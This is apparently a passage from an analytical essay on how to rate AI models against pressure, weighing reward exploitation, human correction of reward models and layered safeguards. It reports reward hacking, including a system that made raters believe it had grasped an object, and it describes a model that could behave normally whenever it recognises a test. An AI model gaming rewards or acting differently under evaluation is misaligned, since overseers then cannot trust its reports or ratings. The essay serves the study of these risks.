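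There is evidence that reward exploitation happens in practice. According to FAR.AI's essay, reward models have given high scores to gibberish, so developers penalise the main system for straying too far from its original behaviour. The search for weaknesses doesn't have to be sophisticated. In the Go experiments, an adversary that started from random play was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. Reward exploitation is also on UK AISI's official research agenda, where *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for training methods that hold up when an AI system tries to manipulate them.

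Critics of the comparison with security point out that a training method has no opponent. Attackers will study a filter that stops 99% of new attacks and may soon get past it almost every time. But a training method that gives models good values 99% of the time doesn't become less reliable with use, because the mathematics of training doesn't change in response. This seems right about the training method, but it doesn't apply to a score that the method is pushing a model to maximise.

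A second objection is that people can correct the score as training goes on. In the example with 100 answers, a bad one wins almost one time in ten. Someone who reads 30 winning answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one, and can then correct the reward model. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the kinds of answer that the main system currently produces. This works if the reader recognises a bad answer. FAR.AI's essay mentions a system that learned during training to make people believe it had grasped an object when it hadn't. The main system may also find new errors faster than people can correct them. How often people have to step in, and whether they can still judge the answers of much stronger systems, are open empirical questions.

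Yudkowsky and the critics would both rather avoid creating an AI that searches for ways around its overseers than defend against one. He thinks the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and he proposes asking whether a design would still be safe if the AI knew everything and could do anything. They disagree mainly about how hard such an AI is to build. The critics expect AI systems to learn common-sense limits from people, such as that people don't want to die, and so to avoid extreme plans. Yudkowsky expects a strong search to find plans that nobody thought to rule out. The evidence from reward models supports his view for today's narrow scores but doesn't settle what much more capable systems will do.

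A system that decides when to fail could defeat any rating based on tests. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that it could behave normally whenever it recognised a test, as some malware does on an analyst's simulated computer.

### How to word the rating

The three views lead to different pressure ratings:

| View | Pressures the rating lists | What it describes |
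|---|---|---|
| Alignment covers every input | Ordinary use and hostile inputs, up to a stated effort | The model alone, with outside filters switched off |
| Misuse is a separate matter | For alignment: deadlines, broken tools and other ordinary pressures. For misuse: attacks, up to a stated effort | For alignment: the model alone. For misuse: the model with its safeguards |
| It depends on the model's job | Whatever pushes on the model in that job | The model in its setting, including the people who correct it |

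Two separate ratings are more informative than one. Adding a good filter should raise a developer's misuse rating but not its alignment rating. If the whole system received a single rating, the filter could hide that the model had become worse. Customers would learn little about the product they use from a rating of the bare model alone.

Both ratings still have to state the model's job. Suppose a company uses one model to answer customers and a copy of it to score answers in training. For the customer service model, a misuse rating might read "withstands 100 attempts per request by an outsider with $1,000". The company can learn almost nothing about the copy from that rating. The copy needs a rating such as "picks a bad answer less than 1% of the time when it chooses among 5,000, if people check 30 of its choices a day". The load in that rating is the size of the search, which a developer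 can measure.

A rating for a model with several safeguards should come from attacks on the complete system. Suppose an input filter, the model's own training and an output filter each miss 1% of attacks. One attack in a million gets through if they fail independently, but one in 100 does if the same disguise fools all three. Siddiqui and colleagues favour several layers because their weaknesses differ, so one may catch what another misses. The dialogue from MIRI casts doubt on this approach. It describes somebody who encrypts a message with twenty amateur codes in a row, which an intern at the NSA breaks in an afternoon. Yudkowsky accepts extra layers as a fallback but wants one main defence that should hold by itself.

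The same dialogue suggests a different kind of entry for a rating. It uses the term "ordinary paranoia" for imagining attacks and blocking each one, for example by hiding the file that contains users' passwords. A better engineer stops assuming that nobody can read the file and has the computer store only a scrambled version of each password. The scrambled version is enough to check a login but hard to turn back into the password, so the engineer no longer has to think of every way to steal the file.

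Most ratings of AI models resemble a list of blocked attacks. A rating could also include the assumptions it depends on: the weights stay secret, nobody has published a universal jailbreak, the filter recognises the request in the attacker's language, and people can still tell a good answer from a bad one. A customer could then check some of these assumptions, and would know the rating had lapsed if one turned out to be false.
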